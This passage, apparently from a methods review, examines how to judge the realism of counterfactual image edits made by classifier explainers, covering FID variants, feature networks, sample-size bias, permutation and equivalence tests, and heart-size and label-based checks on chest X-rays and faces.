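Their other experiments suggest that this classifier tends to separate edited images from real ones either almost perfectly or not at all. When they varied the size of the generator for celebrity faces, a small one had an FID of 51.0 and the classifier was 99% accurate. The standard one had an FID of 42.1 and accuracy fell to 49%, again with precision and recall at 0. Such a modest improvement in the images is unlikely to have removed every visible trace of editing. On SynthDerm, a method called CSVAE had about twice the FID of its rivals (52.6 against 23.8 to 27.5), but the classifier's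 accuracy was only 54.6%. Either FID exaggerates the difference on drawn skin, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues' own argument implies, or the classifier was too weak to detect it. To help decide, one could blur a sample of real images by known amounts and see how faint the blur can get before accuracy drops to 50%.

A strong classifier has the opposite problem, because it can learn to spot edits solely from the faint regular texture that generators often leave and no viewer would notice. An accuracy of 100% may then be weak evidence that the anatomy is unrealistic. Comparing the edits with real X-rays passed through the explainer with a requested shift of zero would show how much of the difference comes from the editing and how much from the generator.

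*A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) compares this kind of classifier test with FID on ImageNet. Even with few images, the classifier test measured a larger difference between synthetic and real images than between two sets of real images. So did the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the features onto many lines and compares the two sets along each. FID showed the difference clearly only with more than 2,000 images. It also gave a larger distance between two sets of photographs without dogs than between a set of dog photographs and a set without dogs. Sample size probably explains much of this, because a set that mixes hundreds of classes needs more images to estimate its covariances accurately.

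### What Inception responds to

These formulas measure different properties of the features, but the feature network decides what the features contain.

*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* tests how closely Inception's features are tied to the ImageNet labels. The experiment selects images from a large generated pool so that each class is Inception's top prediction as often as it is for the real images. This lowers FID substantially, although the pictures look no better. The paper also reports that a generator pretrained on ImageNet reached an FID comparable to that of another generator whose pictures people judged more realistic. FID thus partly measures whether two sets contain the same mix of ImageNet objects. A chest X-ray contains none of these objects, and it's unclear which of the 2,048 features, if any, vary with the width of the heart.

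Inception's features suit some edits much better. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) explains classifiers of ImageNet photographs, for example by turning a zebra into a sorrel horse. Inception learned to recognise both animals, so its features should respond strongly to the change. But ResNet50, the main classifier the paper explains, learned from the same photographs. Patterns that mislead one network often mislead another with similar training, so an adversarial edit might shift Inception's features towards "sorrel" while a person still sees a zebra.

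### The explained classifier's own last layer

One way to ensure that the features respond to the relevant anatomy is to take them from the classifier under study. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) did this for three kinds of medical image in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*. They turned images showing disease into healthy versions, to use as a starting point for a method that marks important pixels. They checked these versions by computing the Fréchet distance on the classifier's second-to-last layer. They argue that distances there reflect the features the model uses to tell healthy from diseased.

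Manometry images are pressure maps of the oesophagus during swallowing. Two methods were used to edit them to look healthy. One uses a variational autoencoder (VAE) and follows the classifier's gradient until the classifier gives the image a 99% probability of being healthy, or until 50 steps have passed. The other uses a diffusion model trained to produce healthy images and doesn't use the classifier. The table gives the distance of each edited set from real healthy images.

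| Set compared with real healthy images | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other real healthy images | 51.5 | 20.7 | 15.8 |
| Real images with disease | 1038.2 | 414.1 | 1239.8 |
| Diffusion edits | 599.1 | 348.0 | 813.7 |
| VAE edits | 443.2 | 388.1 | 291.1 |

The first two rows give the reference values missing from the 2020 tables. On brain MRI, the VAE edits close 78% of the gap between those two rows, and the diffusion edits close 35%. On chest X-rays, they close only 7% and 17%. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that their generators often fail to produce realistic chest X-rays.

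The problem with this feature network is that the classifier computes its output from that layer. An edit can change the output only by changing the layer, so any edit that flips the decision changes these features, regardless of how it changes the picture. Suppose one number in the layer is the classifier's estimate of heart enlargement, with a mean of 0 for X-rays with low outputs and 2 for those with high outputs. Adversarial edits that raise this number from 0 to 2 would have a distance of 0 from the real high-output X-rays, even though the hearts in the edited images are no larger.

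The VAE's lead on brain MRI could therefore come from better images or from its access to the classifier, and the table doesn't show which. The diffusion edits are better evidence because they moved towards the healthy images on all three datasets, even though their generator had no access to the classifier's gradient. The chest X-rays also show that guiding an edit with the classifier doesn't guarantee that it passes. The classifier's decision depends on only some combinations of the layer's many numbers, so an edit can change the decision and leave the other combinations as they were.

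Geiger and colleagues added a check that doesn't use the classifier's features. They divided the average pixel change inside the diseased area, which doctors had outlined, by the average change outside it. The ratio ranged from 1.7 to 3.6 for the VAE and from 2.1 to 5.4 for the diffusion model, so both generators changed pixels more inside the diseased area than outside it. But a final step that suppresses weak changes helped raise the diffusion model's ratio.

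### Adversarially robust networks

A network whose features adversarial edits can't easily change would avoid this circularity. Adversarial training produces such networks by repeatedly altering each training image slightly to cause a mistake and training the network to give the right label anyway. Tiny pixel changes then have much less effect on the network's features. R-FID uses the same formula as FID but computes the features with an adversarially trained network.

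*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* reports both scores for five explainers on photographs of animal faces, using training images of the target class as the reference set. All five search the codes of the same generator. VSGD only follows the classifier's gradient, and REVISE adds a penalty for changing pixels. RSGD and RSGD-C also account for the manifold's shape, which RSGD measures in pixels and RSGD-C measures in the explained classifier's features. PCG, the paper's own method, searches for a short path in the features of an adversarially trained network.

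| Explainer | FID | R-FID |
|---|---|---|
| PCG | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| RSGD-C | 12.7 | 28.3 |
| RSGD | 12.9 | 37.8 |
| REVISE | 18.5 | 50.1 |
| VSGD | 23.5 | 46.7 |

The columns come from different networks and have different scales, so the rise from 18.5 to 50.1 means nothing by itself, and comparisons within each column are more useful. REVISE's score is 2.2 times PCG's on FID and 5.5 times on R-FID. RSGD and RSGD-C are nearly tied on FID but clearly separated on R-FID. REVISE ranks ahead of VSGD on FID but behind it on R-FID, where it is last of the five methods despite having the highest flip rate, 98%. The paper concludes that part of the rivals' FID comes from changes that a robust network doesn't respond to, which fits its assessment of REVISE's example images.

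PCG has two advantages that make its lead less impressive. It optimises distances in an adversarially trained network, and R-FID is computed with another such network. It also starts from a real image of the target class and pulls it towards the query image, whereas the other methods start from the query image. The reference set consists of real images of the target class, so PCG begins its search close to the images its results are compared with. The change of order between REVISE and VSGD is cleaner evidence about R-FID because neither method has these advantages, but it comes from one set of photographs and one run of each method.

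Robust networks are stable because they ignore some fine detail. If a classifier detects lung disease from a faint texture, a correct edit has to change that texture, but a robust network may not detect the change. R-FID would then place the edited images close to images of diseased lungs, as if the edits were adversarial.

### DINOv2 and CLIP

Other candidates come from research on image generators. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) had people judge how realistic generated images looked and compared their judgments with 17 metrics. No existing metric agreed strongly with the human judgments, and people rated images from diffusion models as more realistic than FID and other common scores suggested. Stein and colleagues attribute much of this mismatch to the feature network and recommend DINOv2, which learns from images without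 labels and so isn't built around the ImageNet classes.

The result from Stein and colleagues matters for explainers because the field has moved from GANs to diffusion models. If FID underrates diffusion images in general, it may also underrate diffusion edits compared with GAN edits. But they studied images that were generated whole, and an edit keeps most of a real photograph, so the bias could well be smaller.

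In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana and colleagues make a similar case for CLIP. They found that FID could give a text-to-image generator a better score when it was stopped early than when it was allowed to finish, although people preferred the finished pictures. CLIP is also limited for medical edits because its features reflect what captions mention, and internet captions seldom mention details such as the width of a heart.

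### Networks trained on medical images

In *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation* (2024), Woodland and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet's photographs ranked generators of medical images more reliably than networks trained on RadImageNet, a collection of more than a million medical scans. They trained 16 GANs on four kinds of medical image and computed Fréchet distances with 11 feature networks, some of each type. The ImageNet networks ranked the GANs consistently and in line with human judgement, while the RadImageNet networks gave unstable rankings that disagreed with it. Some researchers have replaced Inception with RadImageNet networks, which seem better suited to X-rays, and these results challenge that practice.

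This is good evidence against assuming that training on medical images helps, but such training might still help with chest X-rays. RadImageNet consists of CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, so a network trained on it has not been trained on chest X-rays either. The human judges also had a different task, telling generated images from real ones. A network could do that well from texture alone and still miss a change in the heart. A network trained to find disease in chest X-rays is more likely to detect a change in heart width, but it may share the explained classifier's weaknesses and respond to the same adversarial edits.

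Researchers can also use the distance between real low-output and real high-output X-rays to choose a network before editing any images. For each candidate, they can divide this distance by the distance between two random halves of the low-output group, and rule out any network where the ratio is close to 1. In the layer that Geiger and colleagues used, the corresponding ratio for healthy and diseased chest X-rays is 20, as expected of a network trained to separate them.

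## Bias in the score, and how to turn a score into a test

Even with a suitable feature network, a distance can be wrong for reasons unrelated to realism. It is too low when the edits were made from photographs in the reference set, and too high when the sets are small or were prepared with different software.

### Overlap with the originals

When the query images also serve as the reference set, an explainer gets a better FID by changing them very little. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) proposed a four-step remedy called split FID.

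1. Divide the query images at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Edit the images in A.
3. Compute the FID between the edits of A and the untouched images of B.
4. Repeat with new random divisions, ten times in all, and take the mean.

This matters for their own explainer, ACE, which runs an adversarial search but passes the image through a diffusion model at each step to filter out meaningless pixel noise. ACE then marks the regions that changed most and restores the original everywhere else, so large parts of each edit are identical to the query image. The ℓ1 version penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes, and the ℓ2 version penalises the sum of their squares. The table compares both with DiME, an earlier diffusion explainer from the same group.

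| Classifier | Explainer | FID | Split FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | DiME | 18.1 | 27.7 |
| Smiling | ACE ℓ1 | 3.2 | 20.2 |
| Smiling | ACE ℓ2 | 6.9 | 22.0 |
| Age | DiME | 18.7 | 27.8 |
| Age | ACE ℓ1 | 5.3 | 21.7 |
| Age | ACE ℓ2 | 16.4 | 28.2 |
| Driving scenes | DiME | 13.7 | 26.1 |
| Driving scenes | ACE ℓ1 | 2.1 | 22.1 |
| Driving scenes | ACE ℓ2 | 3.3 | 22.8 |

On driving scenes, DiME's FID is more than six times that of ACE ℓ1, but its split FID is only 1.2 times that of ACE ℓ1. For the age classifier, the ranking of DiME and ACE ℓ2 reverses between the two scores, although the gap of 0.4 is too small to say which is better.

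In another of their experiments, it is more obvious which images should score better. ACE's intermediate images, from before the final clean-up, can contain visible artefacts. For an age classifier on smaller photographs, these images had a better FID than versions cleaned by a full diffusion pass (3.93 against 4.23), but a worse split FID (6.71 against 6.20). For smiling, the uncleaned images again had a better FID, while the split FIDs were practically equal.

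Split FID's best realistic value is above 0, because even an explainer that returned every photograph unchanged would score the FID between two random halves of the originals. Jeanneret and colleagues' tables don't include that number, but we can put a rough lower limit on it, because the square root of FID obeys the triangle inequality. On driving scenes, ACE ℓ1's edits lie about √2.1 ≈ 1.4 from their originals and √22.1 ≈ 4.7 from the other half of the photographs. The two halves must therefore be at least roughly 3.3 apart, which corresponds to an FID of about 10 or 11. So at least about half of the split FID of 22 comes from the difference between two sets of real photographs.

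A random split can also put the same person in both halves, because CelebA has about 20 photographs per celebrity and many hospital patients have several X-rays. Splitting by person prevents this.

Output matching also avoids the overlap, but only for edits that move the output to a new range. The safest design is to take query and reference images from different people, then match by output.

### One abbreviation, several procedures

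Papers usually call split FID "sFID", but they don't all compute it the same way. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, describe swapping the roles of two halves once and averaging the two results. Sobieski and colleagues describe dividing the images into folds and averaging the FID over "independent counterparts", but this description doesn't specify how many folds there are or which are compared. Researchers who work on image generators also use "sFID" for an unrelated score computed from an earlier layer of Inception.

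Swapping two halves once should give the same value on average as drawing ten random splits. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* warns that the value changes with the split, and drawing ten only makes the result depend less on any one of them. Using more than two folds makes a bigger difference, because each comparison then has fewer images, which by itself raises the score.

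These details matter because researchers copy scores from each other's papers. Farid and colleagues compare their explainer, LDCE, with ACE's published scores, and Sobieski and colleagues then reprint both sets of scores beside their own. On a task that turns cheetahs into cougars and back, ACE ℓ1 has a split FID of 100.5, LDCE has 91.8, and Sobieski and colleagues' explainer has between 26.6 and 39.2, depending on its settings. These values may come from three different procedures.

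The scores in this comparison probably also come from very different numbers of images. Sobieski and colleagues used around 2,000 photographs per task. The flip rates for ACE and LDCE are all whole percentages, as they would be with 100 photographs per task, and the ImageNet validation set has exactly 50 per class, so two classes would supply 100. Farid and colleagues also mention using ACE's "smaller evaluation protocol" here. If the sets were that small, part of the two- to fourfold or greater improvement that Sobieski and colleagues report is due to the difference in sample size.

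The lead of Sobieski and colleagues' method doesn't depend on the copied scores. They also reran a competing method, DVCE, under their own protocol, and its split FID was 1.05 to 2.7 times that of their own method, depending on the task and settings. This comparison is a better guide to the size of the improvement.

### Why small sets look unrealistic

A calculation shows where FID's small-sample bias comes from. Suppose that the 2,048 features are independent, each with a variance of 1, and that we compare two sets of 1,000 images from the same distribution. The average of one feature over 1,000 images has a variance of 1/1,000, so the difference between two such averages has a variance of 2/1,000. The true averages are equal, so this is also the expected squared difference. Over all the features, the mean term of the formula comes to

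2,048 × 2/1,000 ≈ 4.1

although there is nothing to find.

The covariance term adds much more bias. The features can vary in 2,048 independent directions, but a sample of 1,000 images can vary in at most 999 of them. The estimated covariance matrix therefore has a variance of 0 in the other 1,049 directions, and each sample misses different ones. By random-matrix theory, the expected covariance term in this example is about 1,800. Real Inception features have smaller variances, concentrated in far fewer directions, so the bias in practice is much smaller, but the covariance term probably still accounts for most of it.

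Comparing edits with their own originals cancels much of this noise. If each feature of an edit has a correlation of ρ with the same feature of its original, the expected mean term falls from 4.1 to 4.1 × (1 − ρ), or about 0.2 when ρ is 0.95. Split FID is therefore higher than FID both because the edits are no longer compared with their own originals and because each comparison uses half as many images. The scores alone can't separate these two effects.

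Chong and Forsyth (*Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and Where to Find Them*, 2020) proposed correcting the bias by computing FID at several sample sizes n, fitting a straight line to FID against 1/n, and extending the line to 1/n = 0, which represents an infinite sample. They also showed that the bias depends on the generator, so using the same number of images for every method doesn't guarantee a fair ranking.

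The example shows when the correction works. Once each set has at least 2,048 images, the expected FID is close to

(2 × 2,048 + 2,048²/2) / n

which gives 210 for 10,000 images and 42 for 50,000. A line through these two points reaches 0, the right answer. With 500 and 1,000 images, however, the expected scores are about 2,430 and 1,800, and a line through them ends at nearly 1,200. Real features should behave better than this, but extrapolating from a few hundred edits is still risky. The unbiased version of KID doesn't have this problem, although its values scatter widely when the sets are small.

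Small sets are common because edits are slow to compute. Farid and colleagues measured 184 seconds for a single ACE edit on one graphics card, so 10,000 edits would take about three weeks. Sobieski and colleagues gave three adapted image-repair algorithms 24 hours of computing per task, and the algorithms produced different numbers of edits.

| Algorithm | Edits per task | FID, zebra/sorrel | FID, cheetah/cougar | FID, two cat breeds |
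|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRM | about 2,000 | 42.5 | 60.5 | 59.2 |
| MCG | about 800 | 43.2 | 76.6 | 93.7 |
| RePaint | about 400 | 63.8 | 129.3 | 148.7 |

In all three tasks, the algorithm with fewer edits has the worse score. We therefore can't tell from this table whether RePaint produces less realistic edits, though it may well do so. Elsewhere in the paper, Sobieski and colleagues cite having fewer images as one reason for a worse FID. Drawing 400 edits at random from each algorithm would have made the comparison fairer with almost no extra work.

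### Resizing, compression and pixel scaling

Inception takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so almost every image has to be resized first. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2022) found that widely used software libraries don't smooth images enough before shrinking them, which leaves jagged edges that affect Inception's output. If one library resizes the real images and another resizes the edits, FID includes the difference between the libraries.

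The same study found that when the real training images had been through JPEG compression, compressing the generated images too could improve their FID, even though JPEG compression discards fine detail. Many photographs in CelebA and ImageNet are JPEG files, while researchers often save edits without compression.

Pixel scaling can cause a similar problem. Generators often produce values from −1 to 1, whereas image files usually hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. X-ray machines record more than 256 levels of grey, so someone has to choose how to reduce them to 256. If a program stretches each edited X-ray to use the full range from black to white but leaves the real ones unchanged, all the edits will have too much contrast.

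A difference in preparation can matter even when it isn't visible. If it shifts every feature in the example above by only 0.05 standard deviations, each feature adds 0.0025 to the mean term. Together they add 5.1, which is more than the 4.1 expected from sampling noise in that term.

Published comparisons mix image sizes. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* edits celebrity faces at 512 by 512 pixels but compares its FID with ACE's published values for faces at 256 by 256. The two methods also explain different classifiers. For smiling, the paper's method has an FID of 7.6, against 3.2 for ACE ℓ1, and the paper suggests that the main reason is suboptimal fine-tuning of its generator. That may be right, but neither score is reported alongside an FID for real images at the same resolution.

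### A baseline and a permutation test

A score is much easier to interpret when compared with the distance between two sets of real images. For edits that lower the classifier output below 0.2, this baseline can be computed from two sets of real X-rays drawn from different patients, all with outputs below 0.2 and each set as large as the set of edits. Both sets are prepared with the same software, and the distance is computed again for each new pair of draws. If the baseline is usually between 18 and 22, a score of 21 for the edits is within the usual range for real images, while a score of 60 is far above it.

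A permutation test turns this idea into a probability. Its null hypothesis is that the edits and the real images in the same output range come from the same distribution.

1. Compute the distance between the edits and the real images.
2. Put all the images in one pool, shuffle them and deal them into two new sets of the original sizes.
3. Compute the distance between the new sets, and repeat the shuffle, say, 999 times.
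4. Count how many shuffles give a distance at least as large as the one in step 1.

If 12 of the 999 shuffles give a score at least as extreme as the original one, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013. The feature network has to process each image only once, because every shuffle reuses the same features. Small-sample bias doesn't produce false alarms here, since under the null hypothesis the shuffled sets have the same bias as the original ones.

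Shuffling is valid only if the images are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. Five edits of one patient's X-ray aren't independent, so the test should use one edit per patient or shuffle each patient's images as a group. The reference set must also exclude the originals of the edited images, because an edit and its original resemble each other more than two unrelated X-rays do.

### An interval for the distance

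A p-value doesn't say how large the difference is. For that, a distance needs a confidence interval.

The usual bootstrap draws new samples from the data with replacement and recomputes the score each time. It works poorly for FID because a bootstrap sample of 1,000 images contains only about 632 different ones, so it behaves like a smaller set and its FID is too high. The ten splits of split FID don't give a confidence interval either. They reuse the same photographs, so their spread shows how much the score depends on the way the images are split, but not how much it would change with new patients.

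A simpler way is to divide the patients into 20 separate blocks, compute an unbiased kernel distance in each and treat the results as 20 independent measurements. If their mean is 0.012 and their standard deviation is 0.009, the standard error is 0.009/√20 = 0.0020 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.008 to 0.016. The interval excludes 0, so the edits differ detectably from the real images.

### A control with no change requested

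If a generator softens fine texture in every image it produces, its edits will fail the permutation test even if they change every heart correctly.

The control is to take real X-rays that already have low outputs and pass them through the explainer with no change requested. For Singla and colleagues' explainer, the requested shift is set to 0. For a diffusion explainer, the usual amount of noise is added and removed, but the classifier's gradient is left out.

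| Comparison | What can cause a difference |
|---|---|
| Real low-output X-rays with other real ones | Chance |
| Real low-output X-rays with the controls | Chance and the generator |
| Controls with edits into the low range | Chance and the edit |
| Real low-output X-rays with edits into the low range | Chance, the generator and the edit |

Only the third row concerns the edit itself, because both sets have been through the generator. The control should also include the same resizing and saving steps, so that their effects cancel too. The distances in the table don't add up exactly, and a generator may produce more artefacts when it makes a large change than when it makes none. The control therefore estimates the generator's share of the distance but doesn't provide an exact correction.

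ACE needs a different control because it restores the original image outside the regions that changed most. If nothing changes, there is nothing to repaint, and the control could be almost identical to the original. A better control would take the region from a real edit and have the diffusion model repaint it without the classifier.

An experiment by Jeanneret and colleagues suggests how large the generator's share can be. They cleaned the same intermediate images with a diffusion model, using either all of its denoising steps or a faster schedule that skips most of them. For smiling, split FID was 4.6 with all the steps and 10.3 with the faster schedule. By comparison, the finished versions of ACE ℓ1 and DiME differ by only 0.9 on these photographs. The flip rates also differed somewhat (93% with all the steps, almost 100% with the faster schedule), so the two sets of edits weren't otherwise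 identical. Still, the number of denoising steps seems to affect this score more than the choice between the two explainers.

*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* contains something close to a no-change control, though it measures pixel error rather than FID. Its explainer is supposed to leave the background alone, but it has to compress and rebuild the whole image. The mean squared error in the background was 0.0050 after rebuilding, before the classifier had influenced the image, and 0.0081 in the finished edits. Rebuilding alone therefore accounted for about 60% of the background error.

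### Failing to find a difference

If the permutation test gives p = 0.4, it may have had too few images to detect a difference between the edits and real images, so this result does not show that the two are indistinguishable.

If the average of a single feature is 0.2 standard deviations too high in the edits, then with 50 edits and 50 real images, the standard error of the difference is √(2/50) = 0.2, as large as the difference itself. An ordinary test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about 17% of the time, compared with more than 99% of the time with 1,000 images in each set. An explainer is therefore likely to pass a test run on very few images even if its edits are unrealistic.

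Large samples have the opposite problem. With 100,000 images in each set, the test would almost always detect a shift of 0.02 standard deviations, which no doctor would notice or care about. No generator is perfect, so with enough images practically every explainer would fail the test.

An equivalence test is more useful because it checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin that researchers choose before looking at the results. They conclude that the edits are equivalent to real images, as measured by this distance, only if the upper end of the interval is below the margin. Using too few images now counts against the explainer because it widens the interval.

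In the earlier example with 20 blocks, suppose the distance between real low-output and real high-output X-rays is 0.20, and the researchers set the margin at 10% of that, or 0.02. A test at the 5% level uses only the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval, which is 0.012 + 1.73 × 0.0020 ≈ 0.0155. This is below the margin, so the edits pass. They are equivalent to real images within the margin, even though the difference is detectable.

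Choosing the margin is the hard part. Kernel distances and FID are both squared, so a 10% margin allows about 32% of the unsquared distance, which is less strict than it sounds. The distance between X-rays from two hospitals with similar patients might be a better margin, since doctors already accept that much variation. Another option is the distance at which radiologists begin to notice that real X-rays have been blurred. Both choices are debatable, but stating the margin lets readers judge it.

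### What published papers report

The main result tables of Jeanneret and colleagues, Farid and colleagues, Sobieski and colleagues, and *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* give FID and split FID as single numbers, with no intervals, distances between two sets of real images, or equivalence margin. Geiger and colleagues' study of medical images does include a comparison between two sets of real healthy images, but this baseline alone is not a test.

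Such checks would not be hard to add, because these papers already use similar ones for other measures. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* gives 95% intervals for the background error, based on 100 images. Jeanneret and colleagues report a face recognition network's similarity score for pairs of random photographs (0.26, where 1 means identical), which gives readers a baseline for the scores of 0.67 for DiME and 0.89 for ACE ℓ1 on smiling. The same comparison for split FID would need no new edits, only the distance between the two halves of the original photographs.

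## Comparing features that have names, such as heart size

A permutation test on Inception features can show that edited X-rays differ from real ones, but a radiologist can't tell from the result whether the difference is in the heart, the ribs or the contrast. Researchers can instead compare a feature that has a name. For example, they can compare heart size in edited X-rays whose classifier output is below 0.1 with heart size in real X-rays whose output is in the same range.

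As with a feature network, the comparison is useful only if the feature differs between real images that get a low classifier output and real images that get a high one. Heart size differs in this way when the classifier detects cardiomegaly. In 2020, Singla and colleagues found that their classifier's output rose with heart size.

### The heart-size study of 2020

To measure a heart automatically, a segmentation network marks the pixels that belong to it. Singla and colleagues compared heart size in four groups of X-rays:

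- real X-rays that the classifier considers healthy
- real X-rays with an output above 0.9, which it considers enlarged
- edits of the healthy X-rays that raised the output above 0.9
- edits of the enlarged X-rays that lowered the output below 0.1

They ran two kinds of t-test. A paired test takes the difference in heart size between each edit and its original, and checks whether the average difference is 0. The p-value was far below 0.001 in both directions, so the edits changed the hearts, which a purely adversarial edit wouldn't do. But a paired test can't show whether the hearts changed by the right amount.

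An unpaired test compares the averages of two separate groups. Singla and colleagues used one to compare the real healthy X-rays with the edits into the healthy range, and another to compare the real enlarged X-rays with the edits into the enlarged range. Both comparisons are output-matched. The p-value was above 0.01 for the healthy groups and below 0.01 for the enlarged ones. The paper concludes that "we cannot reject the null hypothesis" of identical averages with high confidence.

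That conclusion is hard to defend for the enlarged groups, since most researchers would reject the hypothesis at p < 0.01. It could hold only with a stricter threshold, such as 0.001. But the explainer passes when the test finds no difference, so a stricter threshold makes the test easier to pass.

A p-value above 0.01 doesn't settle whether the healthy groups differ. It could be 0.02, which counts as a difference at the usual 5% level, and even a value of 0.8 wouldn't establish that the groups are equal. The figures therefore support a narrower claim, that the edits changed heart size in both directions but those into the enlarged range still didn't match real enlarged hearts on average.

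### The heart and the lung corner in the 2021 study

In their 2021 preprint, Singla and colleagues used the cardiothoracic ratio instead of heart size. This is the width of the heart divided by the greatest inner width of the chest. Radiologists use this ratio because large people have both wide hearts and wide chests. A ratio above 0.5 is a sign of cardiomegaly.

Singla and colleagues also measured a sign of pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. The fluid collects in the costophrenic recess, the pointed gap between the ribs and the diaphragm at the bottom corner of each lung, and blunts it. Measuring the angle of the recess requires an expert to mark three points on every X-ray, so they trained an object detector to find the recess and used the detector's score for a healthy recess, where a low score suggests fluid.

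The table shows the average measurements. The low range covers outputs below 0.2, and the high range covers outputs above 0.8. Only edits that reached their target range count.

| Measurement | Output range | Real images | Edits into the range | The edits' originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiothoracic ratio | Low | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Cardiothoracic ratio | High | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Recess score | Low | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
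| Recess score | High | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The paired tests compare the last two columns. All four changes went in the medically expected direction, with p < 0.0001, but with so many images even small changes are statistically significant. The test of edits that enlarge the heart used 305 pairs, and the changes had a standard deviation of 0.07, so the standard error was 0.07/√305 = 0.004. An average change of 0.01 would have been significant at the 5% level, although it is only a tenth of the 0.10 difference between the real groups.

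The unpaired tests compare the edits with real images in the same output range. All four found a difference, again with p < 0.0001, so the edits fail the output-matched check on both measurements. The preprint's main text discusses only the paired tests, and concludes that the explanations agree with medical knowledge of the two diseases. The unpaired results are in a supplementary table.

Edits into the high range have an average ratio of 0.50, which is the clinical threshold, although the classifier gives them outputs above 0.8. They cover only 40% of the distance between real low-output and high-output X-rays. Edits into the low range overshoot, with hearts that are narrower on average than those in real low-output X-rays.

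Both sets of edits therefore have hearts that are too narrow, by 0.04 and 0.06. Perhaps the generator draws every heart slightly too narrow, or the segmentation network outlines edited hearts too tightly. In either case, the explainer would be changing the width by about the right amount, with a constant error on top. Adding 0.05 to both averages gives 0.47 and 0.55, close to the real values of 0.46 and 0.56. Alternatively, the explainer may reach the high range by widening the heart a little and changing something else as well. A control with no change requested would help decide between these explanations, but the table doesn't include one.

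The edits move the recess scores 70% of the distance towards the healthy average and 48% of the distance towards the diseased one. A constant error can't explain a shortfall in both directions. Either the edits are incomplete, or the detector is less certain about generated images, which would pull its scores towards the middle.

The table contains a mistake in the recess results. For the low range, the 95% interval for the difference between real images and edits is 0.18 to 0.27, but the averages differ by only 0.08. For the high range, the interval is −0.32 to −0.21, but the averages differ by −0.14. The edits fail even if the averages are right, because the differences would still be about 3.5 and 5 standard errors from 0, assuming the intervals have the right width. The unpaired results for the cardiothoracic ratio don't have this problem.

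### When the measurement is wrong

Singla and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic measurement of the ratio is inaccurate and that the recess detector performs poorly. The X-ray collection they used, MIMIC-CXR, has no expert outlines of hearts and lungs, so they trained their segmentation network on 385 X-rays from other collections.

One of their example images suggests how large the errors can be. The query image is a normal X-ray with a measured ratio of 0.22, less than half the average for real low-output X-rays. When the explainer raises the output to 0.98, the measured ratio is 0.34, still far below the clinical threshold for an enlarged heart. The classifier may be responding to something other than the ratio, but the ratio was so low before editing that the network more likely missed part of the heart or drew the chest too wide.

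If the same measurement errors occur equally often in real and edited images, they mostly add noise to the comparison. Errors specific to edited images do more harm. For example, a network trained only on real X-rays might place a slightly smeared heart border too far in, which would make every edited heart seem too narrow. To check for such errors, radiologists could measure a sample of real and edited X-rays by hand, without knowing which are which.

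A measuring network that helped train the explainer is a poor test of its edits, just as a GAN's own discriminator is. The recess detector was not used in training, but the segmentation network had a small role, because one term of the explainer's loss uses the network's outlines to compare images region by region. The risk seems small, since that term uses outlines of the original X-rays and applies only when the explainer reconstructs those X-rays.

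### The Label Variation Score

Faces come with a longer list of named features, because every photograph in CelebA has 40 yes-or-no labels. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, use such labels to track what an edit changes. For each label l, such as "lipstick", they train a separate classifier oₗ and compare its answers for the query image x and the edit x′. The Label Variation Score (LVS) is the average change over all N query images:

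LVSₗ = (1/N) · Σ JS(oₗ(x), oₗ(x′))

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If p and q are the classifier's probabilities before and after the edit, and m is their average, then

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ)

where i runs over the possible answers, here "lipstick" and "no lipstick". With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the answer stays the same and 1 if it goes from certain yes to certain no. A fall in the lipstick probability from 0.9 to 0.8 contributes about 0.014, and a fall from 0.9 to 0.1 contributes 0.53.

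A good edit should have a high LVS for the label it targets and a low one for unrelated labels. Hvilshøj and colleagues first checked this on FakeMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with randomly assigned labels. A mark in the top-left corner of each image encodes the label, so the digit is irrelevant. They compared three explainers: the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues, a search guided by typical examples of each class, and their own earlier method, which uses an invertible network to both classify and generate images. The invertible network changed the label strongly and had an LVS of 0 for the digits. Both search methods changed the label less and also altered the digits.

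On celebrity faces, the explainers tried to change a classifier's decision about makeup. The invertible network had the largest effect on the answers for "makeup", "lipstick" and "attractive", which one would expect to change together, and little effect on "smiling" and "high cheekbones". The search guided by typical examples flipped the explained classifier's decision in 81% of cases but had less effect on all the separate classifiers. Hvilshøj and colleagues conclude that its edits behave more like adversarial examples.

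The comparison isn't entirely fair to the two search methods, because they explain an ordinary network, while the invertible network explains its own decisions. Hvilshøj and colleagues say this may account for some of the differences, and that they meant to compare the scores rather than the explainers.

They also give a reason for using LVS together with a Fréchet distance, which alone would have misled readers about the quality of ordinary handwritten digits. The distance, computed in the last hidden layer of a classifier, was 50 for the gradient search and 91 for the invertible network, although the gradient search produced the less convincing digits. On faces, it was 206 for the gradient search and 98 for the invertible network.

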